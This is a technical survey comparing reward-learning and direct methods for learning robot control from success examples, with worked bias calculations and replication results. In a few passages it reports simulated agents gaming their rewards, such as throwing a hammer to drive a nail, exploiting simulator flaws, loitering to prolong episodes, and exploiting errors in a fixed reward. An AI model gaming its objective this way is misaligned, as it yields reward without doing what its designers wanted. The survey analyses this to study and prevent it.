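
LFIRL's average correlation with the true reward was 0.77. On a simulated kitchen task, it took 1.9 hours to train, compared with 3.3 for the fastest alternative and 13.7 for IQ-Learn. It performs worse with fewer demonstrations, and its offset is still a choice that can't be checked against the expert's actions. It is also a two-stage method, because it learns the values first but ends with a reward that another algorithm has to optimise.

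### How errors grow with the horizon

Swamy and colleagues compare imitation methods by what they match and in which states. For undiscounted tasks of T steps with rewards between −1 and 1, they ask how far the learner's total reward can fall below the expert's. Let ε be the average mismatch per step that remains after training, measured by the function that shows the largest difference between learner and expert.

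| What the learner matches | What it needs besides demonstrations | Largest shortfall | With T = 100 and ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, along its own trajectories | The environment | 2εT | 0.2 |
| Q-values, in the expert's states | Nothing | 2εT² | 20 |
| Q-values, in its own states | The environment and an expert to consult | εHT | 0.1 if H = 1, 10 if H = 100 |

H limits the loss from a single mistake if the expert takes over afterwards. It is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover. Doubling the horizon to 200 steps doubles the first bound to 0.4 but quadruples the second to 80.

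The quadratic growth comes from mistakes that take the learner into states the expert doesn't visit. Suppose one wrong action at the start breaks the drawer handle, and the learner then loses 1 point at every remaining step. A learner that makes this mistake 10% of the time and is otherwise perfect has an average mismatch of only 0.001 over the expert's 100 states, but it loses about 10 points on average. If the mismatch is measured along the learner's own trajectories, every step after the mistake also counts. To keep that average at 0.001, the learner could break the handle in only about 0.1% of attempts, and it would lose about 0.1 points on average.

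Swamy and colleagues put SQIL in the reward-matching class with GAIL, and ValueDICE with behavioural cloning in the class that matches Q-values in the expert's states. The reward-matching class has the better bound, and SQIL's place in it shows that a method can get this bound without learning a reward model. The method does have to run the policy and observe which states it reaches, which SQIL does and ValueDICE was designed to avoid.

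Reward matching is computationally harder because the learner has to optimise whole sequences of actions. A tree with four actions at each of ten steps has about a million sequences, but choosing an action separately at each of the expert's ten states involves only 40 options. A reward-matching method may therefore have a larger ε for the same computation. The bounds are also worst cases. Behavioural cloning recovered the best policy, once it had enough data, in both simulated environments where Swamy and colleagues tested it.

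Learning a value function can also require a lot of data. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) considers algorithms that derive their policy from a learned value function, and assumes only that a linear model can represent the expert's Q-function. Its lower bound on the data these algorithms need grows in proportion to the number of states. The paper describes methods such as SQIL and IQ-Learn as closely aligned with this class.

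### When a state looks better than success

A more practical problem with bootstrapping is that it can give unfamiliar states a higher value than success, as happened with the block-stacking agents. Ablett and colleagues trained those agents by running SQIL on success examples instead of demonstrations. They treated each example as a state that leads back to itself, so no state should have a higher value than success. They gave success examples a reward of 1 and the agent's steps a reward of −1, which worked better than 0, and multiplied both by 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, and the lowest is −10.

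These limits hold for the correct Q-function, but not for the estimates during training. Suppose the estimated value of the success examples has risen to 6 so far, and the network outputs 9 for an unfamiliar state where the arm holds two blocks. The target for the step leading there is −0.1 + 0.99 × 9 ≈ 8.8, so the policy learns to prefer holding both blocks to finishing the task. Clipping values at 10 wouldn't help, because 9 is within the allowed range.

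Ablett and colleagues therefore compare each value with the current estimate for success. They add a penalty to the Q-function's loss:

λ E[ max(Q(s, a) − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q(s, a), 0)² ]

Q_max is the average predicted value of the success examples, smoothed over recent batches, and Q_min is −10. If Q_max is 6, their setting of λ = 10 gives the guess of 9 a penalty of 10 × (9 − 6)² = 90. Values between −10 and 6 get no penalty.

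The overestimates were worst when the agent also practised auxiliary tasks such as reaching and grasping, which filled the buffer with more varied behaviour. Without the penalty, performance on the simulated block tasks deteriorated during training. The penalty kept values below those of the success examples, and the agent learned to stack blocks and insert one into a tight slot. Results were similar with λ at 1, 10 or 100. Two existing remedies, shrinking all Q-values and penalising the values of unfamiliar actions, produced no successes. On simpler tasks with another simulated arm, the penalty made no difference.

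A separate reward model wouldn't have prevented these errors, because a two-stage method bootstraps its Q-function in the same way. Ablett and colleagues also applied the penalty with DAC's learned reward, but they had to keep re-estimating Q_min because the lowest reward changed as the classifier trained. SQIL's labels are fixed, so the lower limit is known in advance. RCE doesn't need the penalty because its targets already have this safeguard.

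## Which biases a reward model adds and which remain without one

Most of the errors described so far come from limited data or imperfect training, such as when a classifier memorises its examples or a Q-function overestimates values in an unfamiliar state. These errors would disappear with unlimited data and perfectly trained networks. Any remaining gap between what a method optimises and what the person wanted would come from the method's own assumptions. The claim that RCE removes the biases of a separate reward model is easiest to judge under these conditions.

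### What success examples leave open

Suppose a robot has to put an object away on one of two shelves, and either shelf solves the task equally well. The person who supplies the examples usually uses the high shelf because it is at eye level, so 90% of the examples show the object there and the rest show it on the low shelf. Eysenbach and colleagues describe a similar case without the numbers.

To turn the examples into a reward, a method needs the probability that a given state s solves the task. Write p_U for frequencies in the person's own experience. By Bayes' rule,

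p(success | s) = p_U(s | success) · p_U(success) / p_U(s)

The success examples supply only the first factor on the right, their density p\*(s). The second factor is the same for every state, so it only sets the scale. The denominator is how often the person was in state s, whether or not the task was solved. Success examples carry no information about this frequency, however many are collected.

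Suppose the person spent 10% of their time in solved states. If the object was on the high shelf 9% of the time and on the low shelf 1% of the time, the task was always solved when the object was on either shelf, since 0.9 × 0.1/0.09 and 0.1 × 0.1/0.01 both equal 1. If the object was on the low shelf 10% of the time instead, the task was solved for only a tenth of the time it was there, perhaps because it often stuck out over the edge. Both cases produce the same examples, so every method has to assume something about p_U.

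### Three rewards from the same examples

The simplest reward model is a density fitted to the examples. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, fit a Gaussian or a more flexible distribution to states in which the task is complete, and use the logarithm of its density as the reward. They point out that any reward r(s) can take this form, because a density proportional to e^r(s) has r(s) as its logarithm, up to a constant. But a density fitted to examples needn't match the reward that the person had in mind. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

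p\*(s) = p(success | s) · p_U(s) / p_U(success)

The density is therefore high where success is likely, but also where the person happened to spend a lot of time.

The shape of the density model can also add a bias. If the shelves are at heights of 1.5 and 0.2 metres, a single Gaussian fitted to the object's height has a mean of 1.37 metres and a standard deviation of 0.39. Leaving out constants, the reward is −0.06 on the high shelf, −4.5 on the low shelf and −0.45 in mid-air at 1 metre. The robot would therefore get more reward for holding the object in the air than for putting it on the low shelf. A mixture of several Gaussians, which Nasiriany and colleagues also tried, could represent the two shelves separately.

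If a classifier like VICE's takes its negatives from a density q, its ideal odds are

p\*(s) / q(s) = p(success | s) / p_U(success) · p_U(s) / q(s)

The last ratio is the bias. It cancels only if the negatives follow the person's own state frequencies.

RCE's main loss has an implicit reward of (1 − γ) p\*(s)/p(s), where p is the density of states in the recorded transitions. The derivation assumes that p matches p_U, which Eysenbach and colleagues take to mean that the person has the same capabilities as the agent.

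Suppose that the robot's data contain the high shelf 1% of the time and the low shelf 5% of the time, and that the classifier takes its negatives from the same data. The rewards are then as follows, before any logarithm and without the factor 1 − γ:

| | High shelf | Low shelf | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Density of the examples | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 |
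| Classifier's odds | 0.9/0.01 = 90 | 0.1/0.05 = 2 | 45 to 1 |
| RCE's implicit reward | 0.9/0.01 = 90 | 0.1/0.05 = 2 | 45 to 1 |

RCE has the same bias as the classifier, and in this example both are further from the truth than the density model. With γ = 0.99 and an object that stays where the robot puts it, a 45 to 1 preference for the high shelf means the robot would take up to 378 extra steps to use that shelf. If it used the true success probabilities, it would choose whichever shelf it could reach sooner.

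In an appendix, Eysenbach and colleagues write that density models and VICE don't solve the example-based control problem without additional assumptions, whereas RCE is guaranteed to find the best policy. That contrast is too strong, because RCE's guarantee depends on the same assumption about p_U that VICE needs. They also acknowledge that VICE's odds give the right objective when the assumption holds, so the remaining difference is VICE's extra classifier. An ideal two-stage method that uses the odds as its reward has the same objective as RCE if its negatives come from the same data. A positive-unlabelled loss doesn't remove the bias either, since its ideal output is proportional to the same ratio until the output reaches 1.

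LAEO makes the same assumption, but Hatch and colleagues add that a person who collects examples in an arbitrary way is implicitly defining a reward function. On this view, the 45 to 1 preference is what the person asked for, not an error. But the person would have had to know what was in the robot's data. To express indifference between the shelves, they would have to supply examples in the same proportions as that data, about 33 of the high shelf and 167 of the low shelf in a set of 200. The right proportions would change with the robot's data.

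The bias matters less when all the successes are alike. Eysenbach and colleagues report that RCE works even when the assumption fails. For their drawer task, they generated examples by opening the drawer a random amount and placing the gripper on the handle, which is unlikely to match any real frequencies. But the robot only had to open the drawer, so it had no reason to choose between kinds of success. The shelf problem arises when several outcomes count as success and one is easier for the robot but rarer among the examples.

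Labels on the robot's own states would resolve the ambiguity. If a person checks some of the states in which the object is on the low shelf and marks them all as solved, the success probability there is close to 1, even if the examples rarely include that shelf. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) combines VICE with queries for such labels. The labels would help a direct method just as much.

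### What the logarithm adds

Most two-stage methods transform the odds before using them. Fu and colleagues take the logarithm for VICE, and DAC does the same. This adds a bias that RCE doesn't have.

The logarithm changes how the agent weighs risks. Suppose one action leads with equal probability to a state from which the agent always succeeds or to one from which it succeeds 1% of the time. Another action always leads to a state with a 25% success probability. The first action succeeds about 50% of the time, but its average log-probability is −2.30, compared with −1.39 for the second, so an agent rewarded with log-probabilities chooses the second.

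Using log-odds as the reward also turns a harmless scale factor into a constant added at every step. If a classifier trains on ten times as many negatives as positives without correction, all the odds fall by a factor of ten, which doesn't change the best policy when the odds are the reward. The log-odds all fall by 2.30. On the high shelf they go from 4.50 to 2.20, and on the low shelf from 0.69 to −1.61, so the low shelf now carries a penalty. This constant doesn't affect the best policy if every episode has the same length, but it can if the agent chooses when the episode ends.

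Human preferences leave a similar constant undetermined in the rewards learned from them. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that adding a constant to the learned function doesn't change how well it fits the preferences, but can change whether ending an episode is desirable.

### Survival bias

Reinforcement learning code usually assigns zero reward to the time after an episode ends, so the sign of the reward can make an agent prolong an episode or cut it short. If rewards are positive, ending the episode forfeits future reward, so the agent may avoid finishing its task, which is called survival bias. If rewards are negative, ending the episode avoids further penalties even when the agent has failed, so it may end the episode early, which is called termination bias.

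Take γ = 0.99 and three kinds of behaviour. In the first, the agent loiters forever in states where the classifier's output D is 0.5. In the second, it takes ten steps with D = 0.5 and then finishes the task with a step where D = 0.99. In the third, it ends the episode immediately by failing, for example by driving off a ledge, with D = 0.01. The discounted sums of rewards are:

| Behaviour | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
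|---|---|---|---|
| Loiter forever | 69.3 | −69.3 | 0 |
| Finish after ten steps | 10.8 | −6.6 | 4.2 |
| Fail at once | 0.01 | −4.6 | −4.6 |

With −log(1 − D), loitering has a return of about 69 and finishing about 11. Finishing would have the higher return only if D were so close to 1 on the last step that 1 − D was below 10⁻³⁰. With log D, failing at once has the highest return. Only the third formula makes finishing the best of the three behaviors.

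A better classifier wouldn't solve the problem. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider a perfect one that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect R. Or it can alternate between a wrong action and a correct one, which brings in

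γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²)

The loop is worth more than R, the value of finishing, whenever γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, it is worth almost 50 times as much. If wrong actions receive a reward of −R instead, as they can with the log-odds, the loop is worth −R/(1 + γ), and the agent finishes.

The bias sometimes helps. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced DAC's classifier with an untrained one that always output 0.5, so a simulated hopping robot received the same positive reward at every step until it fell. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning, without using any demonstrations. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything. Jena and colleagues found the opposite case in simple grid worlds where the episode ended only when the agent reached the goal. There, an untrained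 classifier with the reward log D was enough to teach agents the task.

The same bias badly hurt learning when a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible. With the reward −log(1 − D) and 600 human demonstrations, the arm completely failed to imitate the humans. DAC learned quickly from the same kind of data.

### Giving the end of an episode a reward

DAC's remedy is to continue every episode after its end. It adds an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode finishes and never leaves. The absorbing state appears in both the demonstrations and the agent's data, so the classifier learns a reward for it, r_end. The total from the last real step onwards is then

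r_last + γ r_end / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the second term is 99 times r_end. Suppose the classifier can't distinguish the agent's absorbing states from those in the demonstrations and gives them D = 0.5. Under −log(1 − D), finishing after ten steps is now worth 72.9 instead of 10.8, slightly more than the 69.3 for loitering. If the demonstrations reach the absorbing state and the agent rarely does, D might be 0.9 there, and finishing would be worth about 217.

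The correction can reward failure more than success when episodes can end in several ways. DAC represents the absorbing state by setting one indicator to 1 and all other features to 0, so the goal and the ledge lead to the same state. With D = 0.9 in that state and the log-odds as the reward, failing at once is worth 213 and finishing after ten steps only 201, because the agent reaches the absorbing state sooner by failing. As the agent fills its data with absorbing states, retraining should lower D there and remove the advantage. But Jena and colleagues found that DAC settled on poor policies in grid worlds where the agent could also end an episode by opening the wrong door or touching lava. Their evidence against the original DAC is limited because they used their own version, which learned only from fresh data, and averaged over three runs.

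They recommend the log-odds without an absorbing state, but their argument assumes a classifier that already rewards the expert's actions. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that early in training the classifier easily recognises the agent's steps, so nearly all rewards are negative. If D is 0.1 on the ten steps before the goal, reaching the goal returns −16.9, while failing immediately returns −4.6. The log-odds can therefore bring back termination bias early in training, when the agent most needs to explore.

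The problem still comes up in robotics. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a large pretrained robot policy with a reward learned from demonstrations in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*. They warn that positive rewards encourage agents to "stay alive" without completing the task, so they bound the reward and shift it below zero. This works when success is the only way to end an episode early. If the robot could also end one by dropping an object out of reach, the shift would encourage that too.

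### Survival bias without a reward model

Direct methods can have the same bias. IQ-Learn's code, for example, assigns a value of zero to everything after an episode ends. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo et al., 2023) shows that IQ-Learn's practical version behaves like Q-learning with one fixed reward for the expert's steps and another for the agent's, such as 1 and −1. With these rewards and γ = 0.99, the agent's expected return is −100 if it keeps receiving −1 forever, but only −1 if it ends the episode on its next step.

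Al-Hafez and colleagues remove the bias by calculating the absorbing state's value directly. Because the rewards are fixed, this value is r/(1 − γ), which is 100 at the end of an expert's episode and −100 at the end of one of the agent's. Ending the episode early is now as bad for the agent as wandering forever. They tested this on a task in which a point had to reach a green area without entering a red one. Entering the red area ended the episode, and the expert never did so. IQ-Learn didn't reach the goal consistently, while the corrected version solved the task. Kostrikov and colleagues had tried a similar formula in DAC and found it much less stable than learning the value step by step, possibly because DAC's rewards keep changing.

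RCE's objective can also favor nearly solving a task over solving it. It counts the discounted time spent in solved states, so an episode that ends at the moment of success scores only 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ = 0.99. Holding a drawer ajar forever, in a position that counts as solved 10% of the time, would score 0.1. The objective makes sense only if a solved task stays solved and keeps adding to the score. RCE's training may hide the problem, because success examples are labeled 1 regardless of what follows them.

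Survival bias is unlikely to explain why the reward-learning methods did worse than RCE on Eysenbach and colleagues' simulated tasks. Those tasks ran for a set number of steps, so an agent couldn't gain by postponing the end.

### Planning for the worst case

Instead of assuming that the person visited states as often as the robot did, Eysenbach and colleagues also consider a version of the problem that assumes nothing about p_U. An imaginary adversary sees the policy and picks the p_U that makes it look worst. The best policy is the one with the highest score under this treatment:

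max over π, min over p_U of Σ d^π(s) · p\*(s) · p_U(success) / p_U(s)

Here d^π is the policy's discounted state occupancy, and p_U(success) is a constant. The adversary wants large values of p_U wherever both d^π and p\* are large, but its choices have to add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p_U(s) ∝ √( d^π(s) · p\*(s) )

If a robot spends half its time with the object on each shelf, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the high shelf and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the low one. Their square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the adversary picks 0.75 for the high shelf and 0.25 for the low one. Without the constant, the score is 0.45/0.75 + 0.05/0.25 = 0.8. Any other choice by the adversary would give the robot a higher score.

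Substituting the adversary's choice into the objective leaves the square of Σ √(d^π(s) p\*(s)). This sum is closely related to the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

H² = Σ ( √d^π(s) − √p\*(s) )² = 2 − 2 Σ √( d^π(s) p\*(s) )

The worst-case score is therefore (1 − H²/2)², times the constant. Eysenbach and colleagues' lemma states it as 1 − H²/2, without the square or the constant, but both expressions have the same best policy. That policy makes its state occupancy as close as possible to the distribution of the success examples:

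| Share of time on the high shelf | H² | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.8 |
| 0% | 1.37 | 0.1 |

The robot's data no longer affect the answer, so the ratio stays at 9 to 1 instead of rising to 45 to 1. The person's habits still affect it, so the best policy divides its time between the shelves 9 to 1, as the examples do, even though both shelves are equally good. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that a policy that visits many kinds of success will keep working if some examples later turn out to be wrong. Here, the robot loses a tenth of its successes if the low-shelf examples are wrong and nine tenths if the high-shelf examples are wrong.

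RCE doesn't solve the worst-case problem directly, but collecting new data may bring it closer to doing so. In a navigation task with two groups of success examples, RCE trained on fixed, evenly spread data went straight to the nearer group. When it repeatedly collected data with its latest policy, it ended up visiting both. This is likely because p\*(s)/p(s) falls for a success that the agent visits often. If the robot starts placing the object on the high shelf 45% of the time and on the low shelf 5% of the time, the ratios are 0.9/0.45 and 0.1/0.05. Both equal 2, so the 45 to 1 preference disappears.

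Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a policy whose occupancy exactly matches the success examples is a fixed point of this repeated version of RCE, so another round needn't change it. They call the result "quite weak" because it doesn't show that repeated RCE ever reaches the fixed point, and because it requires a policy that spends every time step in success states. Such a policy is impossible in most environments, since the agent has to reach those states first.

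The proof also gives little reason to expect RCE to stay at the fixed point. There, p\*(s)/p(s) is the same for every success state, so all policies that remain in success states are equally good, including both the matching policy and one that uses only the low shelf.

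## Head-to-head experiments and a replication that disagreed

In theory, RCE has the same objective as an ideal two-stage method that uses the classifier's odds as its reward. Any benefit from skipping the reward model must therefore appear when real networks train on limited data. In experiments by Eysenbach and colleagues in 2021, RCE outperformed every other method they tested on every task. In 2024, a second group compared RCE with two of those methods on a larger set of tasks that included the original ones, and got a different ranking.

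### The 2021 comparison

The main experiment used seven simulated tasks in which the agent observes positions as numbers. Five involve a robot arm and two a robot hand with many joints. Every method received 200 success examples per task, but no rewards or demonstrations. Eysenbach and colleagues measured progress with a separate score that the agents never saw:

| Task | What the success examples show | Score |
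|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | Drawer open by a random amount, gripper on the handle | Distance the drawer opened |
| Push a puck | Puck at a new position, gripper touching it | Distance the puck moved towards the goal |
| Lift a puck | Puck above the table, inside the gripper | Final height of the puck |
| Close a box | Lid on the box, gripper around its handle | Distance the lid moved towards the box |
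| Move an object between bins | Object in the target bin, inside the gripper | Distance the object moved towards that bin |
| Open a door, hammer a nail (robot hand) | Random picks from the last 50 steps of existing demonstrations | The benchmark's own reward |

Four of the five baselines (VICE, DAC, ORIL and PURL) learn a reward with a classifier, while SQIL assigns a fixed one. RCE did best on all seven tasks, averaged over five random seeds. None of the baselines made any progress on hammering or on moving the object between bins. SQIL came closest to RCE overall, but it made progress only on the two easiest tasks and learned them more slowly than RCE did. All five baselines could learn a very simple reaching task, so they weren't completely broken.

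RCE used the same settings for every task except moving the object between bins, where it took the higher of its two classifiers' outputs instead of the lower. Eysenbach and colleagues don't report a similar adjustment for any competing method, so this result is weaker evidence than the hammering result.

Three more tasks used camera images. In the first, the arm had to reach a puck at a random position. In the second, it had to reach an object whose size changed from one episode to the next, so the agent could never reproduce a success example exactly and had to generalize. The third was to clear an object off the table, and its success examples came from deleting the object from the simulation. Every method made some progress on the two reaching tasks, with RCE learning fastest, but only RCE made progress on clearing the table. SQIL learned the reaching tasks faster than the methods with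 a learned reward, which Eysenbach and colleagues cite as support for their view that cutting out the reward model speeds up learning. On harder image-based tasks, every method failed, including RCE.

RCE's developers first tried adapting C-learning to success examples. On the pushing task, this variant achieved an average return of about 0.07, compared with 0.2 for RCE. Neither method has a reward model, so omitting one isn't enough for good performance.

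### A second group gets a different ranking

*Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* covers 19 simulated tasks and two on a real robot. The simulated tasks include RCE's arm and hand tasks and harder ones, such as stacking blocks and inserting a block into a slot with less than a millimetre of clearance. Ablett and colleagues reimplemented RCE, DAC and SQIL on top of the same code, and again used 200 success examples per simulated task and five random seeds.

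SQIL beat RCE in almost all cases. A poor reimplementation of RCE probably doesn't explain this, because Ablett and colleagues also ran the original RCE code on its original tasks, and it did no better than their version.

Ablett and colleagues also found that agents could score highly on two of the original tasks by exploiting flaws in the simulator. Agents could open the door by hitting the handle without grasping it, and drive the nail by throwing the hammer. These policies would probably have damaged a real robot. Hammering was one of the two tasks that only RCE had learned in 2021, and a high score there doesn't show that an agent can use a hammer properly. The researchers therefore added versions of the hand tasks in which each action is a small change of position, which makes such exploits harder.

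Their own method adds auxiliary tasks. The agent also receives success examples for simple skills such as reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing, and learns a separate policy for each. During training, a scheduler switches between these policies within an episode, so the agent sees more varied situations. The method can be combined with any of the three ways of learning from examples:

| Combined with auxiliary tasks | Learned reward model | Value penalty | Result |
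|---|---|---|---|
| SQIL | No | Yes | Learned fastest |
| DAC | Yes | Yes | Eventually similar to SQIL, but usually slower |
| RCE | No | No | Often far worse than both |

Here a method with a learned reward beat RCE, but the comparison isn't quite even because only RCE lacked the penalty on values above that of success. RCE's targets already have a similar safeguard, but the penalty also acts on the network's predictions, so RCE might still have benefited from it. With SQIL, the penalty mattered mainly on the block tasks, so its absence could explain some of RCE's deficit there, but probably not much of it elsewhere.

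On the real robot, SQIL with auxiliary tasks and the penalty learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while plain SQIL learned neither task. This shows that the auxiliary tasks and the penalty help, but because RCE and DAC weren't part of the test, it doesn't show whether avoiding a learned reward does.

### Why SQIL did so much worse in 2021

Ablett and colleagues trace the disagreement to two features of the SQIL baseline in the 2021 experiments. They report that it trained its Q-function with cross-entropy instead of the original SQIL's squared error, although Eysenbach and colleagues say it used "the standard Bellman loss", which normally means squared error. Both papers report that the baseline also lacked n-step returns. RCE used ten-step targets, and without them it did substantially worse at pushing the puck and opening the drawer.

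Ablett and colleagues then added n-step returns to the cross-entropy version of SQIL, using the 2021 code, and compared the averages over RCE's original tasks:

| Method | Loss | n-step returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQIL as tested in 2021 | Cross-entropy | No | Progress on two of the seven main tasks |
| RCE | Weighted cross-entropy | Yes | Best on all seven in 2021 |
| SQIL with n-step returns | Cross-entropy | Yes | Nearly identical to RCE |
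| SQIL as reimplemented in 2024 | Squared error | Yes | Better than both on average |

Most of RCE's lead over SQIL therefore came from n-step returns, which have nothing to do with RCE's derivation.

The close match between RCE and the cross-entropy version of SQIL is less surprising given how similar their targets are. Both use a target of 1 for success examples. For a recorded step, SQIL's target is γC(s′, a′), the discounted prediction for the next step, while RCE discounts the odds implied by that prediction. With γ = 0.99 and a next-step prediction of 0.9, SQIL's target is 0.891 and RCE's is 0.899. The weights differ much more. SQIL gives every success example and every step a weight of 1, whereas RCE gives this step a weight of 9.9 and each success example a weight of 0.01.

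RCE's weights make its odds proportional to the discounted success probability, but a policy only needs the right ranking. In the three-state chain, the ideal outputs at A, B and G are 0.78, 0.87 and 0.97 for this version of SQIL and 0.71, 0.73 and 0.75 for RCE without κ, so both rank the states in the same order. Ablett and colleagues conclude that the benefit of RCE's targets and weights may be less clear than the 2021 paper suggested.

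The reason squared error did better is less clear. Given the same targets, squared error and cross-entropy have the same best-fitting prediction, the average target, so an advantage for either loss would have to come from how the network trains. The squared-error version also ran in different code from the other two. That code gave the agent three consecutive observations instead of one on the arm tasks, and added small random variations to the success examples. When Ablett and colleagues ran RCE in their own code with the same improvements, SQIL still usually did better. But in that comparison SQIL also gave the agent's own steps a reward of −1 and bootstrapped from the success examples, and RCE does neither. These experiments show that SQIL as a whole worked better than RCE, but they don't isolate the effect of the loss.

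### How much of the gap comes from the reward model

Like RCE, SQIL has no reward model, so comparing the two doesn't directly test whether learning a reward hurts performance. The 2021 evidence on that question is RCE's lead over VICE, DAC, ORIL and PURL, but at least two other differences could have contributed to that lead.

The first is again n-step returns. Eysenbach and colleagues built these four competing methods on DAC's published code, and they don't list n-step returns among their changes. If the four methods lacked n-step returns, some of RCE's lead over them may have the same cause as its lead over SQIL.

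The second is the data used to train the Q-function. RCE trains its classifier, which serves as its Q-function, directly on the success examples. According to Ablett and colleagues, the original DAC uses the examples only to train its reward classifier, and trains the Q-function on the agent's own transitions. If a DAC agent has never opened the drawer, it has no transitions from an open drawer, so its Q-function is not trained directly on examples of success.

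Another of their experiments suggests that this difference is important. They replaced the success examples with the true reward, which was nonzero only when the task was solved, and kept the auxiliary tasks and a form of the value penalty. A perfect success classifier would provide the same reward. The agent never managed to unstack and restack the blocks or to insert one into the slot, although it learned both tasks from success examples. Even an error-free reward was therefore not enough on these two tasks. A reward for success can't guide the agent until it has succeeded at least once, whereas a Q-function trained on success examples has high values at those states from early on and may generalise them to nearby states.

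The fairest test of a learned reward is the comparison between SQIL and DAC with auxiliary tasks. Both methods used the value penalty and trained their Q-functions on the success examples as well as the agent's transitions. On RCE's original tasks, both also used n-step returns. The main remaining difference was that DAC trained a classifier to produce its rewards while SQIL assigned them. DAC was usually slower but reached similar final performance. This supports the 2021 suggestion that a learned reward slows training, but not the stronger impression from the 2021 results that methods with a learned reward can't learn the harder tasks at all.

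Even this comparison is limited, because Ablett and colleagues built their method on SQIL after it did best in their initial comparison, and they also tuned its fixed rewards. DAC dates from 2018, so it may understate what learned rewards can do. On a simulated walking task, *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (2024) found that DAC needed 25,000 expert states to reach about the same performance as a newer diffusion-based method did with 5,000. LAEO's offline advantage over ORIL is also inconclusive, because it could come from avoiding bootstrapping rather than from doing without a learned reward model.

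### Success examples or demonstrations

Both groups also tested whether states from full demonstrations are as useful as success examples. RCE failed when Eysenbach and colleagues gave it states drawn at random from expert trajectories. SQIL also did worse with these states than with success examples, even though it was designed for demonstrations. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that SQIL may really be solving a version of example-based control.

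RCE fails because its derivation assumes that the examples come from states where the task is solved. Suppose an expert takes 50 steps and the drawer is open only for the last ten. Then the drawer is not yet open in 80% of the randomly drawn states, but RCE trains its prediction towards 1 on all of them, so an arm that waits beside the handle looks successful.

Ablett and colleagues found that adding expert steps to the success examples lowers peak performance, which supports the same conclusion. They used the same two difficult block tasks as in the test with the true reward, and tried the expert steps both with and without the expert's actions. Because intermediate states earn as much reward as final ones, they compare the effect to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what its designer wanted.

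They conclude that imitation methods could improve significantly by switching from demonstrations to success examples. Two tasks are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and the agents in this test already had auxiliary tasks to teach them reaching, grasping and lifting. An agent without auxiliary tasks would have to learn these intermediate steps mainly from demonstrations, so it might benefit more from them. The kind of task probably matters as well. Running has no final state to reach, and an expert's strides are all about equally good, so rewarding every demonstrated timestep equally should do less harm.

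### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No comparison published in 2025 or 2026 appears to include RCE. Several test SQIL or other direct methods against learned rewards, but they use demonstrations, and their results don't consistently favour either approach.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, tested nine navigation and manipulation tasks with only a few demonstrations each, varying object positions and other conditions between episodes. GAIL, which learns a reward, succeeded in 35.9% of attempts on average, and SQIL in 14.4%. Their success rates were nearly equal in a maze with a fixed layout, where the agent could easily return to demonstrated states. Liu and Zhang attribute SQIL's poor results on the other tasks to its extremely sparse reward. A learned classifier may also generalise better to new arrangements of objects. Similarly, classifiers outperformed fixed labels in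 the offline experiments by Żołna and colleagues.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning a reward, because GAIL and SQIL used different reinforcement learning algorithms and GAIL's classifier also trained on demonstrations of other tasks. GAIL's results also varied widely between runs. Its success rate for pulling a lever was 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±45 percentage points. A third method, DVD, trained its reward model on demonstrations alone, before the agent started learning. It succeeded in only 14.6% of attempts, which Liu and Zhang attribute to the agent exploiting errors in the fixed reward.

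*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GAIL, SQIL and ValueDICE on robot manipulation tasks from three benchmarks. GAIL did best of all the methods at placing an object on a shelf, but it was unstable and performed poorly on every other task. On the benchmark with the longest training runs, none of the three ever succeeded, and only the paper's own method made meaningful progress. That method uses states from the demonstrations as increasingly difficult goals, so the agent practises the early parts of a task before attempting the whole.

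A later comparison also failed to reproduce IQ-Learn's results. Garg and colleagues had reported near-expert performance from a single demonstration on several simulated robots. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) ran their official code on four such robots, and IQ-Learn did not beat behavioural cloning on three of them. Its scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.03, compared with 0.88 to 1.72 for a new adversarial method that learns a reward. The paper attributes IQ-Learn's failures to instability, a problem more often associated with adversarial methods.

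## How many settings each approach needs

Eysenbach and colleagues write that RCE has fewer settings (hyperparameters) than methods that learn a reward. But how hard tuning is depends more on the share of combinations that give a good policy. If one combination in twenty does, 13 random tries have about an even chance of finding one, and 45 have a 90% chance. If one in five does, 11 tries are enough for a 90% chance. The number of settings doesn't enter this calculation, so an extra setting makes tuning harder only if some of the values a person might reasonably try are bad.

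### What a reward classifier adds

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, built one configurable agent that covers most versions of AIRL and DAC, and listed 56 choices that go into it. Of these, 23 concern the classifier or the reward:

- **The network (7 choices).** These are its inputs, depth, width, activation function and initial scale, and whether to include AIRL's two structural additions.
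- **Its training (3).** These are the learning rate, the number of classifier updates per reinforcement learning update, and the size of the buffer that supplies the negatives.
- **Its loss and regularisation (10).** One choice is which method to use against overfitting, and six of the candidates have settings of their own, nine in total.
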